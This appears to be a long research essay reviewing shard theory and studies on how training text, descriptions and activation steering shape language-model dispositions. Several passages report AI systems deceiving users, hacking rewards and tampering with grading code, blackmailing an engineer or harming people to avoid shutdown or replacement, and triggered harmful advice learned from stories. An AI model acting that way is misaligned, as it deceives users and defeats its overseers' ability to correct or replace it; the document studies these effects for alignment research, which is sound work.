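Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the increase in the most harmful behaviours, such as deceiving users and tampering with the code that graded the model's programs. Weaker effects on subtler kinds of hacking sometimes remained. In a further experiment, the researchers used supervised training to reduce reward-seeking to a very low level, then rewarded hacking in a toy environment. Models trained on descriptions of Claude hacking then sought reward substantially more often than the others. So a description can influence which behaviours later reward strengthens, even after its visible effects have mostly gone. Hu and colleagues present these results as preliminary.

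### Turner's self-fulfilling misalignment

If a few hundred million tokens about AI can change a model's behaviour, the text that developers already train on might do so too. Turner made this argument in March 2025, in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. Much writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, depicts systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model trained on it may learn to expect such behaviour from an AI, and then behave that way when a prompt casts it as an AI. Turner described the idea as still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

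The argument is hard to reconcile with the theory Turner proposed in 2022, under which reading about treacherous machines should teach a model what treachery is without making it treacherous. Turner's later wording and Pope's account of generative values are more compatible with the argument, but neither Turner nor Pope had said that reading a statement about a kind of agent could make a model more like that agent.

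Most of the evidence at the time came from fine-tuning on concentrated sets of documents. A commenter on the post asked for experiments that scatter such text through the pretraining data instead. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports one. It compares four models with 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of selected material. The first model had ordinary training text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most writing about AI. The other two had the ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents, which described AIs behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

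The researchers then asked each model to take the role of an AI and choose between two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The documents covered scenarios similar to 2,671 of the questions, with nearly 3,000 documents of each kind per question. Another 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. For the last column, the models had also been through post-training, and the prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

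| Training text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, other questions | Post-trained, matched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Without most writing about AI | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| With misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| With aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, which extended to questions they didn't cover and persisted after post-training. The evidence is weaker for Turner's claim that text about misaligned AIs makes models misaligned. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance, and the added documents made no difference on the other questions. After post-training, the model trained on more text about misaligned AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text.

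When Tice and colleagues added a tenth as much text about misaligned AIs, and only in roughly the last 9% of base-model training, the rate of misaligned answers on matched questions rose to 67%. When they added it in a final 1%, the rate was 74%. Both figures are well above chance, so descriptions of bad behaviour can make a base model choose it. They also fit poorly with the view that early experience matters most, though shard theorists based that view mainly on learners that choose their own experiences.

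The study is limited because each condition had only one training run, the post-training did not include reinforcement learning, and picking an option in a quiz is very different from acting. The matched documents are descriptions, but they are also very close to worked examples, since they show an AI in almost the same situation choosing one of the same two actions and explain why.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI trained a larger model, similar to its o4-mini, on about 340 million tokens of the same documents. It then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, documents about aligned and misaligned AIs still pushed the model in opposite directions, though less strongly. In realistic conversations and agent tasks, the difference mostly disappeared.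 On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs did better than the one trained on documents about aligned AIs.

### Do the dispositions appear where the theory expects?

Under the reinforcement-history condition, a disposition should appear in contexts like those in which training strengthened it. When a model trains on something like a news report about Pangolin, training strengthens its tendency to continue "Pangolin" with "answers in German". Taken literally, the theory therefore predicts that the model will repeat the description when a text calls for it but won't start answering in German. The smaller models in the early experiments roughly matched this prediction, since they could recall descriptions much better than they could follow them.

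*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in far larger models, with up to 110 billion weights. The models were trained to assign crews to trading ships in an invented world. One model first read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter, a set of fair rules that ignore cost. Another read about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then learned from the same 8,192 examples, in which following the charter and maximising profit always meant choosing the same crew. In later tests where the two meant choosing different crews, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

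So far, the descriptions had determined how the models interpreted identical examples. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model that had read about the charter now followed it only 13% of the time, though in conversation it explained and endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

Reward also weakened the influence of the descriptions. In a smaller model, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised training, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word before choosing profit. A shard theorist can fairly cite these results, because training in the dispatcher's own situation had far more influence per token on what the model did there,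 while the descriptions mostly influenced what it said about itself.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut them down. The researchers first trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declines to do wrong in very similar situations, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Versions of the transcripts with more explicit ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger dataset. The researchers matched this with less than a twentieth as much text, using ordinary conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

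If similarity between situations determined where a disposition appears, training on the transcripts of refusals should have worked best. Training on descriptions alone also improved behaviour in the dilemmas. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't designed around blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

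A shard theorist could reply that the advice and the blackmail scenario are similar in the relevant way because both activate the model's concepts of honesty and harm, and this may well be right. The formula for the effect of a training step could be used to measure this similarity beforehand, by checking to what extent training on a document and training on a behaviour would change the weights in the same direction. But the formula holds for any network trained by small gradient steps, whether or not it contains shards, so someone who explains the same results by personas could use the same measurement.

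### Changing the concept a shard attaches to

Shard theory's claim that shards attach to concepts in the world model gives a better answer. Suppose a child who loves juice learns from her brother that the blue carton contains some. She reaches for the carton, though nobody has ever rewarded her for reaching for anything blue. Her brother has changed her belief about where juice is, so her existing juice shard now leads her to reach for the carton, even though the shard is no stronger than before.

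Turner had used this division of labour himself in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, which sketches how one might train an AI to care about diamonds. The plan starts with a large self-supervised model and aims to make it value diamonds early in the training that follows. What the model has learned about diamonds by then would affect what it ends up valuing.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) reports an experiment that fits this answer well. The researchers trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter base model on different documents. One set explained a preference for certain cheeses as valuing affordability, and the other explained it as a fondness for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art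 and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Both effects were weaker without the cheese conversations. In shard theory's terms, the conversations strengthened a preference, and the documents had determined which concept it attached to.

The same combination of documents and examples also worked in tests of more serious misbehaviour, where an AI agent could harm people to avoid being replaced. It lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another, far more than either method did alone. Li, Wichers and colleagues used supervised examples throughout, so a shard theorist still has to assume that imitation can shape dispositions as reward does.

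The answer also explains why descriptions of other people can matter. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that training on descriptions of AI users was enough to change how much models trusted and cooperated with them. A model that expects users to be dishonest may trust them less even if its own character hasn't changed, just as the child would stop reaching for the juice if she heard it was sour. Training on text about misaligned AIs produced a different pattern of changes.

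A new belief about the blue carton changes what a child does only if the child already wants juice. In a chatbot, post-training may have strengthened a disposition to act as a good AI assistant would, and documents about Claude could then change the network's concept of how such an assistant acts. The base models that Tice and colleagues tested had received no post-training, so a changed concept of AI could affect their behaviour only through their general tendency to continue a text as its apparent speaker would. That explanation works, but it restates the persona account.

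People also learn many of their values through language. Someone can come to abhor slavery, or admire a form of courage, from books and conversation alone. On one view, most human values are webs of association that the brain builds by predicting language, and inborn drives give them force. If that is right, language models are less of an exception than they look, and the original theory relied too much on reward even for people. But this view helps much less with base models, which have the language without the drives. Children also usually learn moral words alongside praise and blame, so the human case doesn't show what words can do by themselves. Nor does it help predict which words will have an effect, since children ignore much of what adults tell them about how to behave.

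### Which descriptions change behaviour?

If descriptions work by changing concepts, opposite descriptions should have opposite effects. They did in the reward-hacking study and in the multiple-choice questions about AI, but not in most of OpenAI's conversations and agent tasks, or after post-training in the models of Tice and colleagues, where models trained on text about misaligned AIs behaved better than those trained on ordinary text. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment failures more salient to a model, so that it learns desirable behaviour more efficiently from later training. Shard theorists could similarly say that a clear concept of treachery gives post-training something to attach an aversion to. This explanation is sensible, but the theory doesn't predict whether a story about a treacherous AI will make a model treacherous or help it learn not to be.

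One possible rule is that models pick up traits from characters whose role resembles their own. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on stories about human helpers who turn harmful when someone insults them. The trained assistant gave sensible advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, but after a rude message from the user, it recommended bypassing the breaker, which is a safety device. The assistant seems to have picked up the trait because the helper's role resembled its own, and it picked up the trigger as well. A disposition to do harm when insulted is what shard theorists mean by a shard, though this one came from fiction about someone else. However, the stories did show the helpers' behaviour, so they were less purely descriptive than the documents about reward hacking.

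A description of Claude evidently affects a model only to the extent that the model treats Claude as itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of their tests when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model then fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. Even after training on documents about Claude's principles, their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

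Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, though. Tice and colleagues also tried old novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion, and these helped their models far less than the article-like documents did. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with stories of well-adjusted AIs, which reduced misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3 when added to the other documents. Their stories narrated the character's reasons and state of mind, and their models were more capable, so either difference could account for the better result. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know what such a story needs in order to work.

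Several studies also suggest that descriptions work better when they come with examples. The charter in the shipping experiment had seven clauses, two of which never came up in fine-tuning. Reading about the charter raised the largest model's compliance with those two from 19% to 53%. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples of those clauses with general descriptions of the same length, the improvement shrank. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that documents with examples of a behaviour consistently outperformed documents that only described it. In that study, the documents with examples totalled almost twice as many tokens, which may explain part of the difference.

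Researchers found these regularities by experiment, not by deriving them from shard theory. The theory's answer about concepts could still yield a prediction that a description changes a model's behaviour only if it alters a concept that already guides the model's decisions, and that the effect grows with that concept's influence. An experimenter could first estimate the influence by suppressing the model's representation of "AI assistant" or "Claude" and measuring how much its choices change, then train the model on descriptions. If documents about a concept with no measurable influence changed behaviour as much as documents about an influential one, the theory's answer would be wrong.

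## Searching for shards inside trained networks

An experimenter has to find a concept in the network before measuring how strongly it guides the model's choices, and the 2022 essays don't explain how to find one. When Chan summarised shard theory in December 2022, he complained that it had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying one in a given agent. He didn't know how he would find one in a neural network, or even in himself.

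Jacob Drori, who studies how trained networks represent information, later tried to make the 2022 definition precise enough to code. He proposed recording every change that reward training makes to a network's weights, then training a sparse autoencoder on these records. The autoencoder, itself a network, would learn to rebuild each change from a few recurring patterns. Two reinforcement events would count as similar if their weight changes shared a pattern, and that pattern would be the shard. Drori called his choices somewhat arbitrary and reported no results. The records would be huge, since each would contain a number for every weight in the network.

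The same procedure could work for pretraining, with prediction updates in place of reward updates. But later training can undo an earlier change, so a pattern in the updates might have no effect in the finished network. Researchers looking for shards therefore also have to examine what the finished network does.

### Three tests

The 2022 definition suggests three tests of whether a component of a network is a shard. In the intervention test, researchers check whether altering the component changes the network's decisions. In the context test, they check whether it is active in only some situations. In the history test, they check whether it came from training in situations like those that now activate it. That training must have involved reward under the original theory, but it could be text prediction under the extended theory.

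All three tests assume that a network has parts that researchers can study separately. Beren Millidge, a machine learning and neuroscience researcher, questioned this in 2022. He took shard theory to predict that loosely connected subnetworks compete to determine the output, each producing a behaviour that reward had strengthened. He described two alternatives. A network might use most of its computation to interpret the situation and then compute a single action, so any competition would be between interpretations. Or it might be one big circuit, in which every reward slightly changes everything.

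Millidge found the evidence mixed. In image classifiers, curve detectors feed into fur detectors, which feed into dog detectors, and these are too intertwined to separate. Transformers, the design used for most language models, looked more promising because researchers had isolated circuits in them that do specific jobs. Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, and he thought this might encourage separable parts. But he warned that people understood transformers less well than image classifiers, and he knew of almost no studies of the insides of large networks trained with policy gradients.

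One of the circuits he mentioned, the induction circuit, continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. It is active only in some contexts and it changes the output, so it would pass the context and intervention tests. Few people would call it a value, though, even in the broad sense used in the 2022 essays.

### A network that looks for cheese

Chan had suggested looking for shards in small reinforcement learners, and Turner's team soon did so. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the network received a reward of 10 whenever it reached the cheese, which was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top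 right corner.

For the context test, the team used about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model that used three distances predicted whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the outcome even after the team controlled for the number of steps. If the network pursued cheese efficiently, only the number of steps would affect its behavior, so seeing cheese nearby seems to trigger the pursuit. This finding is less firm for related networks trained with the cheese in larger or smaller areas. In four of the thirteen the team analysed, straight-line distance had no effect or a slight effect in the opposite direction.

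For the intervention test, the team looked about halfway through the network, where its activity forms 128 grids called channels. Eleven of these were visibly active at the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in those eleven channels with activity from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels influence the network mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

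A control experiment gave weaker results. Averaged over every square of 30 mazes, replacing the eleven channels changed the probabilities of the network's moves by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For eleven randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Replacing the original eleven had a larger effect when the cheese was in a random place, as expected, but Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is smaller than it should be if the channels tracked only the cheese.

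The team also found that changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network could often send the agent to a chosen place. To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading there. In small mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked better still, so the network must also track cheese in ways the team hadn't found.

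Turner wrote in a comment that the team had looked for shards and that he thought it had found them. The eleven channels clearly pass the intervention test, but they may represent where the cheese is without creating the network's attraction to it. The team computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network seek cheese less, often exactly as if the cheese had been hidden, while adding it had no effect. This resembles the child who learns that the blue carton contains juice, because the edits may change the network's representation of the cheese but not its attraction to cheese. A later part of the network must turn that representation into movement, and that part would be a better candidate for the shard.

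The network is a good subject for the history test because it was trained only by reward. Mini and colleagues didn't trace the eleven channels to particular rewards, but related networks can be compared by where the cheese was during training. One trained with the cheese always in the corner square, and another with it always in the two-by-two area around that square. Neither pursued cheese outside the top right region, while networks trained with cheese in larger areas did. A network that always finds cheese in the same spot can earn its reward just by going there, so shard theory would predict this result, as would any theory in which a learner picks up whatever reliably led to reward.

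### Adding a vector to GPT-2-XL

Members of the same team, including Turner and Udell, then tried a similar intervention on a base model. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, used GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that was already old at the time. They ran it on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and recorded its internal activity at one layer. The difference between the two records is called a steering vector. They then gave the model an ordinary prompt and added the vector to its activity at that layer:

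new activity = h + c × (h₊ − h₋)

Here h is the model's activity on the ordinary prompt, h₊ and h₋ are its activity on the pair of short prompts, and c sets the strength. The unaltered model completed "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the "love" vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

The team also made a vector from the word "weddings" and a blank. At the best layer, the vector raised the share of continuations with wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. It also made the model better at predicting sentences about weddings and no worse at predicting others.

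GPT-2-XL had received no reward, so under the original theory it had no shards to find. The vectors would be good evidence for the extended theory if they passed all three tests. They pass the intervention test, but the researchers chose when to add them, and didn't measure when the model activates the same directions by itself or trace the vectors to training text. The intervention could also produce behaviour that no prompt would. The researchers imagined a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians, which would rightly assign eloquent mathematics a low probability. Adding a vector might still make the model write it. That would show that the model has both abilities, but not that it was ever disposed to combine them.

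### Why steering is weak evidence for shards

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent many concepts as directions in their internal activity. The further the activity extends in the "wedding" direction, the more strongly the network represents weddings. If the hypothesis is right, adding a vector in that direction should make the network write about weddings, whether or not any part of the network favours them.

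Suppose that a model computes the logit of token a from its final activity h as w_a · h, where w_a is a fixed list of numbers for that token. Adding c × v to the activity then has this effect:

change in logit of a = c × (w_a · v)

If w_a · v is 1 for "bride" and 0 for "spoon", then with c = 3 the odds of "bride" over "spoon" rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. A vector added at an earlier layer has less predictable effects, because later layers transform it, but the reasoning is similar. The calculation is the same whether v represents a value, a topic or a language.

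So successful steering supports linear representation at least as much as it supports shards. Shard theorists expect shards to attach to concepts in the world model, and steering helps find those concepts. But the theory doesn't require a shard to be a direction. A shard could be a more complicated computation that no single vector captures, in which case a failure to steer wouldn't count against the theory. Millidge's reason for expecting separable parts in transformers is similarly ambiguous, because contributions that add up in the residual stream make it easier to steer with any concept, not just shards.

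Removing a component may be more informative than adding one, because it shows what the component was already doing. The trait studies that followed activation addition mostly tested how well a direction could steer the model. In the coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to predict that the toss would give it the task it preferred. If removing one direction eliminated this bias but the model could still describe its preferences, that direction would look more like a shard than like knowledge of the Assistant.

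### Directions for character traits

Chen and colleagues extended the method to character traits in 2025. They had a chatbot answer questions while acting out a trait, such as evil, and again while acting out its opposite. The difference between its average internal activity in the two cases gave a direction they called a persona vector. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues adapted this to base models, which don't reliably follow instructions, in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). They described a character called Alex, who "operates with intent to cause harm", and had the model continue a story in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet.

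They applied the method to 17 versions of a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, saved at different points in pretraining. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed even earlier, because the method works only once the model can write coherently. The direction for evil reached its full steering effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Directions from early in pretraining could also steer the finished chatbot, even though the earliest ones differed considerably from their final versions (a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means identical). The main results held for a second model, Apertus-8B, except that most of its evil directions from pretraining had almost no effect on the finished chatbot.

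Reward therefore can't have created these directions, which is consistent with both the persona selection model and the extended shard theory. Post-training changed how strongly the directions affected the chatbot. For evil and sycophancy, most of the reduction in this effect came from training on preferences between pairs of responses, and the later reinforcement learning stage added little.

The persona vectors pass the intervention test. Steering with a vector extracted from descriptions of Alex raised the average evil rating of the model's continuations by about 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100, from below 2. It worked in dialogue and narration as well as in descriptions. But the vector could just represent the fact that Alex is evil. Vectors from earlier versions of the model, which rarely managed to act out a trait when asked, could also steer as strongly as vectors from later versions,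 so a strong steering effect doesn't show that a model is strongly disposed to have the trait.

The context test remains open too. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed each direction from text they had selected for showing the trait, so its activity is bound to differ between text that shows the trait and text that doesn't. A better test would record when the direction becomes active in ordinary documents and check whether that activity predicts what the model writes next.

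### The direction associated with the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing context in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three chatbots with 27 to 70 billion weights play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. They then subtracted each chatbot's average activity in the roles from its average activity in normal replies. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how closely a model's behavior matches its usual Assistant character.

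Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to claim another identity. One chatbot playing an economist normally named its developer when asked where it came from, but after steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to comply with prompts asking them to adopt a harmful character. Lu and colleagues also tried intervening only when the activity fell below a typical level for the Assistant. This reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

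The models also moved along the axis without any steering. They stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, so the direction's activity depends on context. Models further from the Assistant end were also more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, although the role they were playing mattered too. Models playing an angel and models playing a demon were about equally far from the Assistant end, but those playing a demon gave more harmful answers.

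This is better evidence for a shard than the wedding vector, but the axis is graded, with no threshold separating active from inactive. A shard theorist might say that reward strengthened Assistant-like behaviour mainly in practical tasks, which would explain why it persists there and weakens elsewhere. Counting how often each type of conversation occurs in a model's post-training data, which is public for Olmo 3, could test this. Lu and colleagues didn't compare the drift with training data.

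To look for the axis in base models, Lu and colleagues ran the Gemma chatbot's role-played replies through the corresponding base model. The main directions separating the roles were nearly identical in the two models. They also used the chatbots' axes to steer two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, while the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a spiritual purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mostly inherits from helpful human characters that the base model already represents, and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI. As with the other directions, this doesn't show that the base model is itself inclined to be helpful.

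### Tracing behaviour back to training text

The history test requires linking a component to the training that produced it. OLMoTrace searches the training data for passages with the same wording as a model's output. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a model wrote a Chinese story about a little princess with a pet fox, and the tool found the matching words in the pretraining text. This kind of search works for memorised wording, but a disposition can appear in sentences that nobody has written before.

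Influence functions are more general. They estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a training passage had counted for slightly more or less. For a training passage z and a test passage q, a common version of the score is:

influence of z on q = ∇L(q) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the prediction loss, and H describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. Multiplying by the inverse of H gives less importance to weight changes that would make the model worse at predicting its other training text. Without H, the score is the product of gradients that helped explain why paraphrased descriptions of Pangolin worked better than copies. A high score means learning z should also have made q more probable.

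The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets the score as the trained model's sensitivity to giving a passage more weight, not as a forecast of how the model would change if it were retrained without that passage.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores find the right text. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test questions that only the first models answered correctly, and checked whether the influence scores pointed to the removed sentences. With the best method, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the right pattern for phrases such as "there are few cars", but only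 30% did for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the share was at most 35%. A simple keyword search found relevant sentences for reflexives every time.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". In one experiment on facts such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy on those facts by less than four percentage points. If even a simple fact depends on so much scattered text, a disposition like stinginess probably does too, and it will be hard to tell which training contexts produced it.

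The results come from one training run per condition and may differ for larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier studies in which influence functions showed more abstract connections as models grew. But in one of those studies, with models of 7 and 35 billion weights, documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time. The results may also depend on when a passage appears in training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that different examples move a model most towards its final weights at different stages of pretraining.

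Work on values is rarer. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) cites a study in which animal-welfare advocates' edits to Wikipedia influenced language models' predictions. In that study, concrete statements about companies' commitments had more total influence than evaluative scorecards. In the paper's own experiments, which measured how models reason about animal welfare, moralised descriptions had more effect than concrete ones. The two studies measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but they show that the text that affects a model's predictions about animals may not be the text that affects its reasoning about them.

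Researchers can also use gradients to sort a model's behaviour into groups. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud and colleagues conjecture that a language model consists of many separate skills, each with its own module in the network. To look for them, they computed the gradient of the loss for many individual tokens and grouped tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions, since tokens that rely on the same module should have gradients that affect the same weights. The method found many coherent groups, although the researchers called it crude and computationally demanding. It also assumes that the model needs only one skill to predict each token, which they considered unrealistic.

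These groups resemble Drori's proposed shards, with prediction in place of reward. But the gradients come from a trained model, so they show which predictions rely on the same weights now, not which past training built the module. A group of tokens that all continue a numbered list is also very different from a value.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) combined influence functions with trait directions to measure how much each training example contributes to activity along a direction such as "evil", instead of to the probability of a particular sentence. They fine-tuned models on four datasets, each half harmless and half made up of material such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples made the models substantially less evil. A much simpler method, which only checks how strongly each example activates the direction,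 was about 20 times faster and did nearly as well in many cases.

This experiment combines the intervention and history tests by linking a direction that affects behaviour to the examples that strengthened it. It also suggests that the examples that strengthen a trait tend to activate its direction, which is close to what the extended shard theory requires. But Kowal and colleagues traced the traits only to fine-tuning data, and the models already had a direction for evil from pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues left to future work the question of which pretraining text forms such directions.

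Nobody appears to have used influence functions or gradient clustering to test shard theory. Any such test will have to avoid circularity. Gradient descent produced every behaviour a model has, so an influence function will always rank some training passages highest. If "similar contexts" simply means those passages, every behaviour meets the reinforcement-history condition. The experimenter would need to judge similarity separately, for instance by having people label the passages without seeing the scores, and then retrain the model without the similar ones. For the miser's diary, one run could leave out passages in which people hoard money, and another could leave out equally influential passages that have nothing to do with money. If the two removals weakened the model's stinginess equally, that behaviour would fail the reinforcement-history condition, even in a version that accepts text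 in place of reward.

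## What the extended theory predicts and whether the predictions held

In a 2022 comment on the central essay, Fabien Roger wrote that he couldn't see what shards predicted beyond what was already expected of a neural network. He compared the essay's picture of the brain to AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. In his description, one part of AlphaGo's network turns the board into an internal representation, another proposes moves and learns by something close to self-supervised learning, and a third, the value head V, learns from rare rewards how good a position is. Shard theory seemed to him to keep this design but replace V with a collection of shards. He objected that V is already a neural network, and neural networks often learn to respond differently in different contexts.

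Roger wondered whether sharding was only a way to describe networks in human terms or a claim about what kind of network V is. He could think of only one distinctive prediction, that different parts of V might have difficulty reflecting on themselves. He thought this prediction was weak because people don't reflect on themselves much either.

His objection is stronger for a base model, which has no value head. Its training also depends on context at every step, since a model that ignored context could learn only how common each token is. Saying that a base model's behaviour depends on context therefore does little more than describe its training task.

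Nobody seems to have answered Roger directly. When another reader asked for falsifiable predictions, a proponent replied that the easiest way to refute the theory was to disprove its assumptions. The theory would be in doubt, the proponent said, if the brain didn't do reinforcement learning or if evolution had built specialised modules for most human values. The proponent added that the theory doesn't rule out wide ranges of values, and shouldn't, because people's values vary widely.

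This reply doesn't help with base models. The extended theory assumes only that they learned from text, which everyone knows, so the only way to test it is to find a kind of behaviour it rules out.

### Sunflowers and chihuahuas

Proponents mainly defend the theory by arguing that a learner's history limits which shards it can have. In the central essay, they illustrate this with an invented claim that people among tall sunflowers become timid and easier to sell things to. They find no past rewards that could have produced such a shard, only pleasant associations with sunflowers, and conclude that the shard doesn't exist. They use the same reasoning to explain why people defer to a man in a lab coat but not to a chihuahua.

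Readers already knew that people don't behave like this around sunflowers or chihuahuas, so ruling it out was not a risky prediction. One commenter doubted that the theory rules it out at all, because if people were timid among sunflowers, a shard theorist could say that they had learned to be timid in nature and that sunflowers are a strong symbol of nature.

The essay uses shards to explain the sunk cost fallacy, the reluctance to give up a course of action after investing in it, but it also mentions an experiment with pigeons that appears to contradict this explanation. It allows that the theory may not cover every case or may have been misapplied. Both possibilities are reasonable, but they also make it easy to excuse a failed prediction.

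The extended theory likewise rules out a pretrained model having a disposition that nothing in its training text supports. Suppose researchers invent a flower called the vellin and pretrain two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy is also trained on stories in which people lose their nerve near vellins. The copy trained without those stories should not make its characters timid whenever a vellin appears. Because the researchers control the text, they don't have to decide afterwards which passages count as relevant.

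However, the same prediction follows from the persona account, or simply from the assumption that models learn from their training data. To make a distinctive prediction, the extended theory would have to predict how far the timidity spreads. It might predict that a character who was timid in the stories becomes bolder as the format becomes less like a story, for example in a court transcript or a shopping list. The persona account predicts that the character should stay timid in any format.

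### What Pope predicted in 2023

Pope told AXRP that falsifiable predictions are hard to derive from an account of human values because people differ so much. He considered most of the theory's successes retrodictions, or explanations of things people already know. One was the sunflower case, and another was that the best methods for training AI had come to resemble the brain's combination of prediction and reward. But he had also used this resemblance to support the theory's assumptions about the brain, so it can hardly count as an independent success.

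He also counted the "sheer degree of contextuality" in the values of language models as a success for the theory. The rival he had in mind was expected utility theory, in which an agent ranks all outcomes on a single scale and aims for the highest average. Language models don't pursue one quantity in every conversation, so the evidence does favor shard theory over that rival. But it doesn't favor shard theory over the persona account, or over the plain observation that models learn to continue many kinds of text.

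The host asked whether this meant that future systems would not optimise for roughly the same thing regardless of context. Pope said he did predict this, but that one might be able to build a system that optimised that way. He said it would be very useless, like the model that turned every conversation into a wedding party. The host replied that even turning every conversation into a wedding party takes flexibility, since each conversation poses a new problem.

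The host's point matters for any test of the theory because a system can behave differently in every context while pursuing one aim. A chess program plays different moves in different positions, but always to win. Such a program is useful despite having only one aim, so Pope's prediction makes sense only for general-purpose systems. It has held for those so far, since chatbots and agents still take on new aims with each request. But developers train them to do that, and Pope's qualification would let him dismiss many counterexamples on the grounds that the systems aren't useful.

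When the host asked what shard theory itself contributed to his optimism about AI, Pope said it implied that self-supervised learning plus reinforcement learning could produce actual values. He didn't think shard theory alone implied much more than that. Some people are evil, so a theory that ruled out evil values would be wrong about people. Shard theory alone implies even less about base models, because they are trained only with self-supervised learning.

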